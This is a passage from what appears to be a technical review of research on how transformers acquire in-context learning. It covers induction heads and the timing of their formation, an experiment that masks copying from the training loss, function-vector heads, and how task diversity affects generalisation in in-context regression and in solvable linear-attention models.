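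Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, separated these effects by keeping the number of tokens per update fixed. They trained transformers to predict rows of cells in which each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and models trained on rows of 512 cells had made no progress after 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed the models' attention towards the right cells, the models learned almost at once. This confirms that finding the right position is harder in a longer context, at least when the position follows a fixed rule. An induction head has to find the position by content, and context length might affect that differently.

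The same difficulty probably exists in ordinary text, but the benefits of extra predictions and extra repetition hide it. If so, it should begin to show once those benefits level off. The results of Aoyama and colleagues contain hints of this. Lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates before onset by only about 11 per cent, although their formula predicts 35 per cent. In another series, with a batch of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the onset seemed to become later again at the longest contexts. The researchers say they don't know whether retrieval difficulty caused this or whether it would happen in other settings. Their formula may therefore not hold for the very long contexts of current language models.

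### Adding repeated sentences to training text

Adding more repetition to the training text might help models learn to copy. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) tried this with linear attention models, which have difficulty copying. Linear attention replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary, so processing long texts takes less compute but exact retrieval is harder to learn. The researchers measured how well the models retrieved information, but not whether induction heads formed.

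One study trained models with about 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of educational web text. Only 1.7 per cent of tokens in such text completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context, but this was enough for a standard transformer to learn to copy repeated text. Given a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by the same passage again, it correctly predicted 95 per cent of the tokens in the repeat. A linear-attention model predicted 56 per cent. When the passage was twice as long, the linear-attention model did hardly better than the roughly 50 per cent it would have predicted without seeing the passage before.

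The linear model had enough memory to do much better. After further training on copying alone, it reproduced 4,096-token passages with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy at predicting unseen text fell from 49 to 22 per cent. How much repetition a model needs therefore depends on its architecture, and supplying it by replacing ordinary text with copying exercises can make the model worse at predicting other text.

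Lindqvist and Orvieto next tried a milder approach. During the last fifth of training, they copied passages of about 64 tokens to a later point in the same context, at a rate of 10 per cent. This raised the share of tokens that completed a rare repeated pair from 1.7 to 2.9 per cent. They also tried giving extra weight in the loss to tokens that the model predicted much better with a long context than with a short one.

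Averaged over four linear designs, the repeated sentences improved accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 10.9 percentage points, and both changes together improved it by 18.5 points. But average perplexity on two standard language tests rose by 2.0. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Higher rates of repetition brought smaller additional gains while the loss kept rising.

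The rise in perplexity doesn't seem to come simply from replacing fresh text with repeated text. One model trained with both changes from the beginning saw much less fresh text, but its perplexity rose by 1.8, compared with 1.9 when the changes came only at the end. Its extraction accuracy reached 48.9 per cent, close to the 52.1 per cent of a standard transformer with ordinary training. The researchers think that the extra emphasis on retrieval makes the model slightly worse at everything else. The gains in retrieval were also uneven, and some models became worse at certain versions of a task that involved finding a number or phrase hidden in a long text, especially when the prompt didn't repeat the exact words that came before the answer in the text.

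These experiments changed how much repetition a model sees or how much that repetition counts in training. Sahin and colleagues, whose work the next section describes, left the text unchanged but stopped rewarding the model for copying from it.

### How much depends on chance

Two models trained with identical settings may develop an ability at different times. Baherwani and colleagues studied this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random starting points for each size. In one test, a model was given a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. They looked for the first saved version of each model that gave the right answer.

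Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while others of the same size did. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In each model that learned it, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next.

Changes in attention explained much of the jump. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version that had just learned the task and imposed them on the version before it, without changing its weights. This recovered most of the improvement. The important heads included one that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to be copied, as in an induction circuit. The test is somewhat biased toward this result because the researchers chose the 16 heads that had the largest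 effect on the same prompt. It still shows that the earlier version could already use the right information once it attended to the right tokens.

This variation seems to conflict with the consistent onsets that Aoyama and colleagues found. In their repeated runs, the number of updates before the onset typically varied by 2 to 16 per cent, and model size made no clear difference. But they measured when any head's attention began to change, whereas Baherwani and colleagues measured when a model first answered one particular prompt correctly. Heads might start to form at about the same time in every model but take very different amounts of time to become reliable enough for a given task. Aoyama's group found that correct answers came slightly later than the change in attention. The two smallest Pythia models also fall outside the range of sizes that Aoyama's group studied.

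Chance matters most for the boundary between frequency and reliability. Aoyama and colleagues trained only one model for each combination in their grid, and they repeated runs only on natural text in which heads formed readily. Well away from the boundary, a second run would probably give the same result. Close to it, some models might form induction heads while others trained on the same data did not. The boundary would then be a band in which heads form with some probability, instead of a line. Training several models for each combination would show how wide any such band is.

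Training data can also make induction appear sooner without any added repetition in the text itself. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained models with 160 million weights on artificial sequences before moving on to web text. Some sequences consisted of brackets that had to close correctly, and others came from neural cellular automata, in which a neural network repeatedly updates a grid of cells. Both kinds made the models complete a repeated pair earlier, even counting the extra training, and lowered their loss on web text after 5,000 steps. They didn't consistently help with continuing a numbered list, and none of the models learned the string-copying task in that time. Each condition had only four random starting points, which is few given how much the timing varies.

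## Does in-context learning survive when copying is not rewarded?

An induction head can only repeat what is already in the context, but models also use context to produce answers that aren't there. The proposal by Olsson and colleagues covers these answers too, and in one version of it, a model has to learn to copy before its other in-context abilities can develop. Sahin and colleagues point to a precedent in another type of language model, where attention to grammatical structure had to appear before the model could acquire grammar. They tested whether copying plays a similar role by training a model that gained nothing from copying.

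### Tasks that copying can and can't solve

In an extractive task, the answer is in the context. For example, a prompt may show several lists of three words, each followed by its first word, and end with a new list, whose first word is the answer. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that the context doesn't contain. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". The examples show what kind of answer to give, but the model has to recall the name of the capital from its weights.

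Copying can still help with some abstractive tasks. If a task has only four possible answers, the right one will often appear among five examples, so a model that copies an answer from them will sometimes be correct. Sahin and colleagues therefore tested each abstractive task twice, once with ordinary examples and once with examples whose answers all differed from the correct one.

### Removing the reward

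They trained two models with a billion weights each, using the settings of the Pythia models, the same random seed and the same 41.7 billion tokens of The Pile. One was an ordinary model. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared together in the same context. They call this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Take this sequence, with each word as one token:

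*New York is bigger than New Haven but New York*

The last "York" doesn't count towards the loss, because "New York" has already occurred. "Haven" counts, and so does the last "New", because "but New" has not occurred before. The model still reads every token, but the loss excludes its predictions of tokens that an induction head could have supplied.

This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the tokens. A stricter version also excluded near-copies, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which raised the share to 52.5 per cent. The researchers identified near-copies by comparing the vectors that a trained model uses for each token.

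Aoyama and colleagues varied the repetition itself. Here it stays the same, and only the reward for predicting it changes.

### Less copying, similar few-shot accuracy

At the end of training, the masked model was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing a repeated random sequence, and the strictly masked model was 89 per cent less accurate. Accuracy also fell on extractive tasks. For example, the ordinary model was 96 per cent accurate at giving the first of five words, while the masked model was 17 per cent accurate.

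Training on fewer predictions doesn't explain this. As a control, Sahin and colleagues trained a model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued random sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the masked model.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Their scores rose abruptly early in training and later declined. In the masked model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps, without the phase change.

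Models can also form fewer induction heads when a separate module does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion weights a module that copies tokens from the context. The rest of the network then formed 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15, and the models copied better than ordinary ones.

The masked model kept its ability on abstractive tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent after five examples.

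| Tasks (number) | Ordinary model | Masked model | Ordinary model, answer not in examples | Masked model, answer not in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters, such as capitalising a word (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, such as past tenses (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
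| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary examples, the masked model scored slightly lower overall than the ordinary model, entirely because of the three passage tasks. On the other 31 tasks, it averaged 20.4 per cent, compared with 18.8 for the ordinary model. The passage tasks have few possible answers, and the ordinary model's lead on them disappeared when the examples no longer contained the right answer, so much of that lead probably came from copying.

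A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights gave a similar result. With ordinary examples, the masked model scored 25.2 per cent and the ordinary model 23.0 per cent. Without the answer, they scored 30.3 and 18.4 per cent. Many of these scores are low, though. The smaller models translated only about one word in twenty correctly, so the experiment gives little evidence about the harder in-context tasks that larger models can do.

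### Why the token-loss difference misleads here

The masked model hardly learned from context, as measured by the token-loss difference. Sahin and colleagues also trained two more pairs of models with other random seeds, on different hardware. The ordinary models' difference rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and settled at 0.42. The masked models' difference stayed near zero and then turned negative, so they predicted the 500th token less well than the 50th.

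The measure averages over all tokens, and copying has a large effect on the average. Suppose a third of the tokens at position 500 complete a pair that appeared earlier in the text, and almost none do at position 50. If learning to copy lowers the loss on those tokens by 1.2 nats, the difference between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 rises by 0.4 nats, even if nothing else improves. A model that avoids copying does badly on those tokens. Because they are more common late in a text, its difference can fall below zero even while it gets better at using context in other ways.

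The researchers therefore recalculated the measure using only samples in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completed an earlier pair. On these samples, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. The comparison somewhat favours the masked model, because it was trained to predict only such tokens, but this does not affect the finding that the ordinary model showed no jump.

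The timing also suggests that the jump mostly reflects copying. In the extra runs, until step 3,000, both kinds of model had accuracy below 3 per cent on abstractive tasks whose examples did not contain the answer. Their accuracy then rose together. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had peaked 1,400 steps earlier.

### What the masking left in place

Sahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly. They added a penalty for prefix-matching attention, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. They also reset any head whose prefix-matching score went above 0.3, but in a model with 160 million weights, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. The model still learned to copy as long as the data rewarded copying, so they changed the reward.

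However, their rule not only removes the reward for copying but also discourages it. In the example about New York, "Haven" counts towards the loss, and an induction head would have predicted "York" there. Copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is wrong at every position that still counts, because the rule excludes the positions where it would be right. As one would expect, the masked model became less accurate at repeating ordinary text over the course of training.

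This matters for the tests in which no example has the right answer. Each example has a separator, such as a colon, followed by an answer, so a head that matches the final colon with the earlier ones will promote an earlier answer. That is always wrong in these tests, and the masked model was trained heavily to avoid it. In the sentiment task, the answer is either positive or negative, and all five examples have the wrong label. The masked model got 36.8 per cent right and the ordinary model 2.7 per cent, but a habit of not repeating could produce that gap without any better grasp of the task. The tests with ordinary examples favour copying, and the masked model did about as well on them as the ordinary model. It therefore probably lost little abstractive ability overall, but it is much less certain that it gained any.

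Some prefix matching also survived. The researchers suspect that part of it comes from the model's initial weights. Previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads may happen to respond to their output. To test this, they took a partly trained ordinary model and inserted the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head into the untrained version. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded were among the top five in the fully trained model.

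This shows a slight initial tendency but doesn't explain how one head in the masked model scored above 0.8. The masked loss may also reward matching for a different purpose, since a model has to identify what followed a token last time in order to avoid predicting it. Six of the masked model's ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token that a copying head would promote, compared with two of the ten in the ordinary model. If this explanation is right, the experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that other abilities build on copying than against the idea that they build on matching.

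The strictly masked model did less well, averaging 10.9 per cent on abstractive tasks with ordinary examples, about half the ordinary model's score. When the examples did not contain the answer, the two models differed significantly on 26 tasks. The strictly masked model scored higher on 16 of these, but its average was still lower, at 12.8 per cent against 15.1. These results could mean that abstractive abilities do depend on some looser form of copying.

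Sahin and colleagues reply that the stricter rule also removes useful training on things other than copying. They describe it as a stress test, with the threshold deliberately set low enough to match each token with its four nearest neighbours on average. They add that the strictly masked model could hardly copy at all, yet named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1 per cent against 29.6 per cent) and translated better. These points are reasonable, but the control that excluded tokens at random was matched only to the milder rule. A control that excluded 52.5 per cent of tokens at random would show how much of the damage comes from having fewer tokens to learn from.

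Even the milder result shows only that abstractive abilities can develop without the phase change, not how they develop in ordinary training. Deleting the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to almost nothing, while the masked model's accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers deleted more heads. The ordinary model may therefore rely on part of the induction circuit for abilities that another model can acquire while relying on it less.

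*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of an individual token. Models use these heads for tasks such as translating a word, but they need token-level heads to copy nonsense. When Feucht and colleagues deleted the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Sahin and colleagues found concept heads of similar strength in their masked and ordinary models. The original 2022 proposal included looser forms of induction, and the masking experiment does not refute that part of it.

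### Function-vector heads

Before the masking experiment, there was already evidence that induction heads aren't the main support for few-shot tasks in finished models. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), compared them with function-vector heads, whose output tells the rest of the model which task to perform. To find these heads, researchers take the following steps:

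1. They give the model many prompts with worked examples of one task, such as naming capitals, and average each head's output over those prompts.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. They replace one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the first step. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks.

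Across 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, the top 2 per cent of heads by this score and the top 2 per cent by prefix matching were mostly different heads, and in seven of the models the two sets didn't overlap. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so deleting induction heads can also remove strong function-vector heads. Deleting all the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the ones that were also strong function-vector heads, the harm in models with more than a billion weights was about the same as from deleting random heads. Deleting function-vector heads that weren't induction heads still did serious harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

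The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million weights, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though less so as models grew. Induction heads therefore seem to drive in-context learning by this measure, but hardly seem to matter by few-shot accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that function-vector heads appeared in the Pythia models at around step 16,000 of 143,000, long after induction heads. Many of them had high prefix-matching scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggested that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with something else, and their prefix-matching scores fall as they take on more functions. They considered this less likely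 because function-vector heads with no sign of induction strongly affect accuracy. To test the first idea, they proposed removing induction heads during training.

The masking experiment comes close to that test. Sahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads still formed in the masked model, and that deleting them hurt abstractive tasks more than deleting heads with high prefix-matching scores did. So a large set of strong induction heads isn't a necessary stage. It might still help, since the masked model trained for only 19,900 steps. That is not far beyond the point where function-vector heads appear in Pythia, where their scores keep rising until the end of training.

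The change from induction heads to function-vector heads is also weaker evidence than it looks. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models of about a billion weights and found that induction appears early but moves between heads throughout training, and that even dominant induction heads lose the pattern. If heads often stop doing induction anyway, a function-vector head that began as an induction head didn't necessarily need that stage.

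### Phrases that follow the same pattern

If exact repetition doesn't teach a model to do abstractive tasks, parallel structures in ordinary text might. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the one that designed CoQE, had proposed them as a source of in-context learning before the masking experiment. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context that follow a similar pattern, such as "rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". Such a pair is a little like two examples of the same task, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

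To find these pairs, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on a batch of earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether it then predicted the last token of a later phrase better. If it did, the phrases probably had something in common. The pairs were 343 tokens apart on average. The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each pair with a random one, continued training four GPT-2 models on the altered text, and tested them on nine simple tasks with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

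| What they disrupted | Average relative fall in accuracy above chance |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text, but not through parallel structures | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, except exact repeats | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

After fine-tuning on each task, the models did as well as models trained on randomly altered text, so they hadn't just become worse at the tasks. Accuracy on a copying task also fell by 81.8 per cent, even when the researchers left exact repeats intact and disrupted only the other parallel structures. Practice with loosely similar phrases apparently helps a model copy in a few-shot prompt, so the influence may be the reverse of what the induction hypothesis suggests.

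These percentages probably overstate how much in-context learning depends on parallel structures. Random endings take away practice and also teach the model that similar phrases earlier in the context are a poor guide to what comes next. Chen and colleagues chose this method deliberately, because their models could already learn from context and leaving tokens out of the loss would have let the models keep that ability. Their experiment therefore shows what can undo in-context learning in a trained model, but is less informative about what first produces it.

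Still, the results of the two experiments are compatible. The milder masking rule excluded only exact pairs, so looser parallel structures still counted towards the loss, and the masked model could have learned abstractive tasks from them. The stricter rule probably excluded some of these structures along with the near-copies, which might be another reason it did more damage. Training a model from scratch with parallel structures left out of the loss would test this directly.

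Chen and colleagues found many kinds of parallel structure, from matching punctuation to basketball players followed by their positions. They treat each kind as a small task and suggest that the variety of these tasks lets a model handle new ones. But they varied how many parallel structures the text contained without separately varying the number of kinds.

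## How many different tasks must training contain before a model handles new ones?

Researchers have no agreed way to count the tasks in a corpus of ordinary text, so it is hard to test whether the variety of those tasks lets a language model handle new ones. Most of the evidence comes instead from in-context linear regression, a problem in which researchers can set the number of tasks exactly and calculate the best possible answer.

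### A regression problem in the prompt

Each task is a hidden list of D numbers, the weight vector w, which defines the problem and is separate from the network's own weights. The prompt contains pairs of an input x, which is also a list of D numbers, and a target y:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D + noise

The network receives several pairs made with the same w, then must predict the target of a new input, the query. Suppose D is 2 and there is no noise. If the input (1, 0) has the target 2 and (0, 1) has the target −1, then w must be (2, −1), and the target for the query (3, 1) is 5.

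In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed set of M weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution, with each vector defining one regression task. Every training sequence used one of these vectors, with new inputs and noise. They tested the transformers on the same M tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

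Here, unlike in the Omniglot experiments, a network that has memorised all M tasks still needs the context to identify the current one.

### The best predictor for old tasks and the best for new ones

The memorising predictor assumes that w is one of the M training vectors. It measures how badly each vector fits the examples so far, then averages the vectors, with the most weight on those that fit best:

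error of task i = sum over the examples of (y − prediction of task i)²

share of task i = exp(−error of task i / 2σ²) / (sum of the same quantity over all M tasks)

estimate of w = sum over the tasks of (share of task i × its weight vector)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalising predictor assumes only that w came from the Gaussian distribution. It is a standard method called ridge regression:

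estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X is a table with one example input per row, y is the list of their targets, and I is the identity matrix. In one dimension, the estimate is the sum of x × y divided by (the sum of x² plus σ²). The σ² pulls the estimate towards zero, but matters less as examples accumulate.

Suppose D is 1, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.25. Every example has x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero each time. The table shows each predictor's estimate of w.

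| True w | Examples seen | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 (training task) | 8 | 1.000 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 1 | 0.964 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 8 | 1.000 | 0.48 |

The first example from the new task has the target 0.5. The squared error is 0.25 for w = 1 and 2.25 for w = −1, so the shares are 98.2 and 1.8 per cent and the estimate is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. Further examples only move the memorising predictor's estimate closer to 1, the nearest training task. The generalising predictor converges more slowly on a training task, but it approaches the right answer for any w.

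### Where transformers switch

Raventós and colleagues used 8 dimensions, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. They varied the number of tasks up to 2²⁰ (about a million).

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did as well as the memorising predictor on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it increasingly behaved like ridge regression. Because this change was gradual, the researchers looked for a threshold by training the transformer on more sequences without adding tasks. The extra training encouraged memorising with up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), but from 2¹⁵ (32,768) it moved the transformer's predictions closer to ridge regression. The threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of further training reverses. Transformers trained on far fewer tasks than this already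 beat the memorising predictor on new tasks.

The threshold depended on the model and the problem:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Four layers and vectors half as long | lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks |
| More layers or longer vectors in this small model | higher |
| Longer vectors in the main model | unchanged |
| Twice as many training steps | unchanged |
| Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) | lower, but with less accurate predictions |
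| 8, 16 and 32 dimensions | roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks |

Larger models probably need more tasks because they can memorise more, at least until something other than size limits them. To compare dimensions, the researchers used a larger transformer, lengthened the context and kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, which is slow compared with the exponential growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible weight vectors.

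They also trained the small transformer for up to two million steps. With few tasks, its predictions approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, a form of the fading discussed in later sections. The number of steps before the closest approach grew in proportion to about M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. With more than 1,024 tasks, the predictions were still getting closer when training ended. Raventós and colleagues took this difference as a sign that training itself works differently with many tasks. But they note that training was finite and used a shrinking learning rate, so the predictions could still move away from ridge regression much later.

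### Why beating the memorising predictor is surprising

The memorising predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training set, meaning that no predictor can achieve a lower average loss on the training tasks. Another predictor can do better on new tasks, where this guarantee doesn't apply. Training pushes the transformer towards the memorising predictor, so it is surprising that the transformer ends up with one that has a higher training loss.

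Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer does well on new tasks simply because it stores only approximate versions of its thousands of training tasks. They replaced each task stored in the memorising predictor with a narrow Gaussian distribution centred on it. Even with the width that worked best on new tasks, this predictor did worse than the transformer.

They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better on these than the memorising predictor. With 1,024 it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. They think something in ordinary training, which they did not identify, favours the more general solution even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

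The result counts against the idea that in-context learning is just Bayesian inference over the tasks seen in training. But the transformer could still be doing inference over a broader set of tasks that it has, in effect, extrapolated from the training tasks. When the training tasks came from a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian, transformers trained on enough tasks matched the best predictor for that distribution.

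### Number or spread?

In these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A thousand nearly identical tasks might prepare a model less well than a hundred varied ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, therefore varied how much the tasks differed from one another.

The researchers used weight vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap around one point, the pole. On a globe, a cap that extends 90° from the North Pole is the northern hemisphere, and one that extends 120° reaches 30° south. They trained transformers on caps extending from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°, with 50 examples per sequence and a new task from the cap for each sequence. They measured the error on tasks at different distances from the pole.

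With caps narrower than about 120°, the transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where the closest training task was more than 50° away. Noisy targets raised the threshold to about 135°.

In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94 per cent of all possible tasks. The generalisation is therefore less impressive than it might seem from the angle. But coverage can't fully explain the threshold, which was also near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere. The threshold also didn't change between transformers with two, three and ten layers.

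Transformers trained on a narrow cap also needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares (ridge regression without the pull towards zero) for tasks within that cap, because training had already narrowed down the likely answers. Above the threshold, transformers performed much like least squares.

The angle probably varies with the setup. It was about 135° in a classification task. For a small nonlinear function, it was about 135° when Goddard and colleagues drew the weights of the function's two layers from separate spheres, but about 60° when they drew all the weights from one sphere.

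To see how number and spread interact, they trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of every width. There were three outcomes:

- With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, they handled new tasks everywhere.

Models needed more tasks to perform well within wide caps, perhaps because the same number of tasks was spread more thinly. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on how widely they are spread, and later work suggests that the shape of the task set can matter more than its size.

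### Tasks that share some directions

Spread can also mean that different groups of tasks depend on different parts of the input. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied groups of tasks in which each group's weight vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. For example, one group might use only features 1 to 8 of the input and another only features 5 to 12, so both use features 5 to 8. The study compared a mixture of two such groups with a single group whose tasks each use all 12 features.

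They wanted to explain why transformers trained on several kinds of function at once can leave the early plateau in the loss sooner than those trained on one kind. They analysed a single layer of linear attention whose weights start very small. Both groups provide training signal for the shared features, which therefore receive twice as much as the others and are learned first. This increases an overall scale factor in the network, which then speeds up learning of the remaining features. If κ is the fraction of features that the groups share, the time needed to leave the plateau, relative to the single group, is about

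(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

In the example, κ is 4/12 and the ratio is 0.85, so the plateau is about 15 per cent shorter. The plateau shortens most, by about 17 per cent, when the groups share about 17 per cent of the features, and it doesn't shorten at all when they share none or all of them. The derivation relies on an unproven assumption about how the shared and separate features grow together, though simulations agreed well with it. GPT-2 models also left the plateau sooner when they trained on mixed groups.

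Diversity may not be what speeds up learning in this theory. The equations depend on the tasks only through the average strength of each feature, so a model trained on a single group of tasks with the same uneven average strengths would learn just as quickly.

Kwon and colleagues also proved that the best linear-attention model can handle tasks that combine features never combined in training. For example, it can handle tasks that mix features 1 to 5 with features 6 to 10, even if each training task uses features from only one of those groups. With very long prompts, its error falls to the level of the noise. A GPT-2 model trained on two such groups also had almost no error on mixed tasks, given enough examples.

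Neither model could handle features that no training task had used. If the training tasks together use q features and a test task points at an angle θ away from them, the error of the linear model is

q × sin²θ + σ²

With q = 10 and θ = 30°, this is 2.5 plus the noise, a quarter of the error from always answering zero. More examples don't help, because training never taught the model to use the missing features.

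Kwon and colleagues conclude that a transformer can generalise to every weighted combination of its training tasks (their span), but not beyond it. The claim that it can generalise across the whole span is harder to accept than the claim that it can't go further. In experiments by Goddard and colleagues, transformers trained on narrow caps of a sphere failed elsewhere on the sphere, even though a narrow cap spans all 10 dimensions.

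The difference may be that the groups in the subspace study are centred on zero, so a feature is as likely to have a negative weight as a positive one. The tasks in a narrow cap all point in roughly the same direction, which a transformer can exploit. Early in training on a 45° cap, for instance, the transformer behaved as if it used only the part of each input that lay along the pole's direction. Covering every feature therefore seems necessary, but it isn't always enough.

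### What exactly solvable models predict

Linear attention also makes it possible to calculate how many tasks a model needs. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024), the model multiplies each example's input by its target, averages the results and passes the average through a single matrix Γ:

prediction = query × Γ × (average of y × x over the examples)

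A minor term also depends on the average size of the targets. The average of y × x points roughly along w, so the model only has to learn a correction that can work for any task. Training then becomes a ridge regression problem with about D² unknowns, which Lu and colleagues solved for very large D.

They measured how much larger the error was on new tasks than on training tasks. With long contexts, ample training data and noise-free targets of variance 1, this gap is

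1 − M/D if M is less than D, and 0 otherwise

With 100 dimensions and 60 training tasks, the gap is 0.4, because 40 of the 100 directions never occur in training. Kwon and colleagues found the same limit for missing features. With shorter contexts, the gap doesn't disappear when the number of tasks (M) equals the number of dimensions (D), but it shrinks in proportion to D/M as tasks are added. The memorising predictor would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with D.

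According to this formula, 8 tasks are enough for a model to perform equally on old and new tasks in 8 dimensions. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold above 16,000, but theirs is the point where additional training stops encouraging memorisation. Lu and colleagues also trained a small transformer with ordinary attention, and its performance gap between old and new tasks approached zero with fewer tasks than dimensions. But a small gap doesn't guarantee good predictions, since a model that is equally bad on old and new tasks also has no gap.

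The theory predicts that longer contexts usually help, but that with too few training tasks, the error on new tasks can grow without limit as contexts get longer. Lu and colleagues attribute this growth to training without regularisation. They also found that the error peaks when the number of training sequences is close to D², the number of values the model has to learn. They doubt that this peak would occur in language models, which usually see each piece of text only once.

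*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) calculates how the errors of a similar model change during training, without assuming that D is large. With 10 dimensions and 100 examples per prompt, training on 10 prompts brought the training error close to zero but increased the error on new tasks. Training on 100 prompts steadily reduced the error on new tasks. However, every prompt had its own task, so these results don't separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data. The model has 110 adjustable weights, and 10 prompts may be too few to determine them.

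These models leave out much of what makes the question hard for real transformers. In the versions studied by Lu and colleagues and Bai and Huang, each input shares a position with its target, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head to combine them. Their training loss also has no separate minima for memorising and generalising, so the model cannot get stuck in one or jump to the other. The version studied by Kwon and colleagues does have a plateau, because it keeps several weight matrices that multiply one another.

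Most importantly, the theory leaves out the memorising predictor. That predictor has to compare the context with every stored task and give exponentially more weight to better matches, which a single layer of linear attention can't do. The theory can therefore predict when such a layer has been trained on enough tasks to handle new ones, but not when a transformer that could memorise the tasks will generalise instead.

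## Which circuits form as the number of training tasks grows?

The regression experiments measured how a transformer's predictions change as it trains on more tasks, but they didn't trace the circuits behind the change. Researchers have done both with Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain counts as one task. A transformer with only two layers can learn to predict these chains, which makes the circuits much easier to trace.

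### Counting single states and counting pairs

This table defines a chain with two states, A and B. The network never sees the table, only sequences that the chain produces.

| Current state | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 20% |

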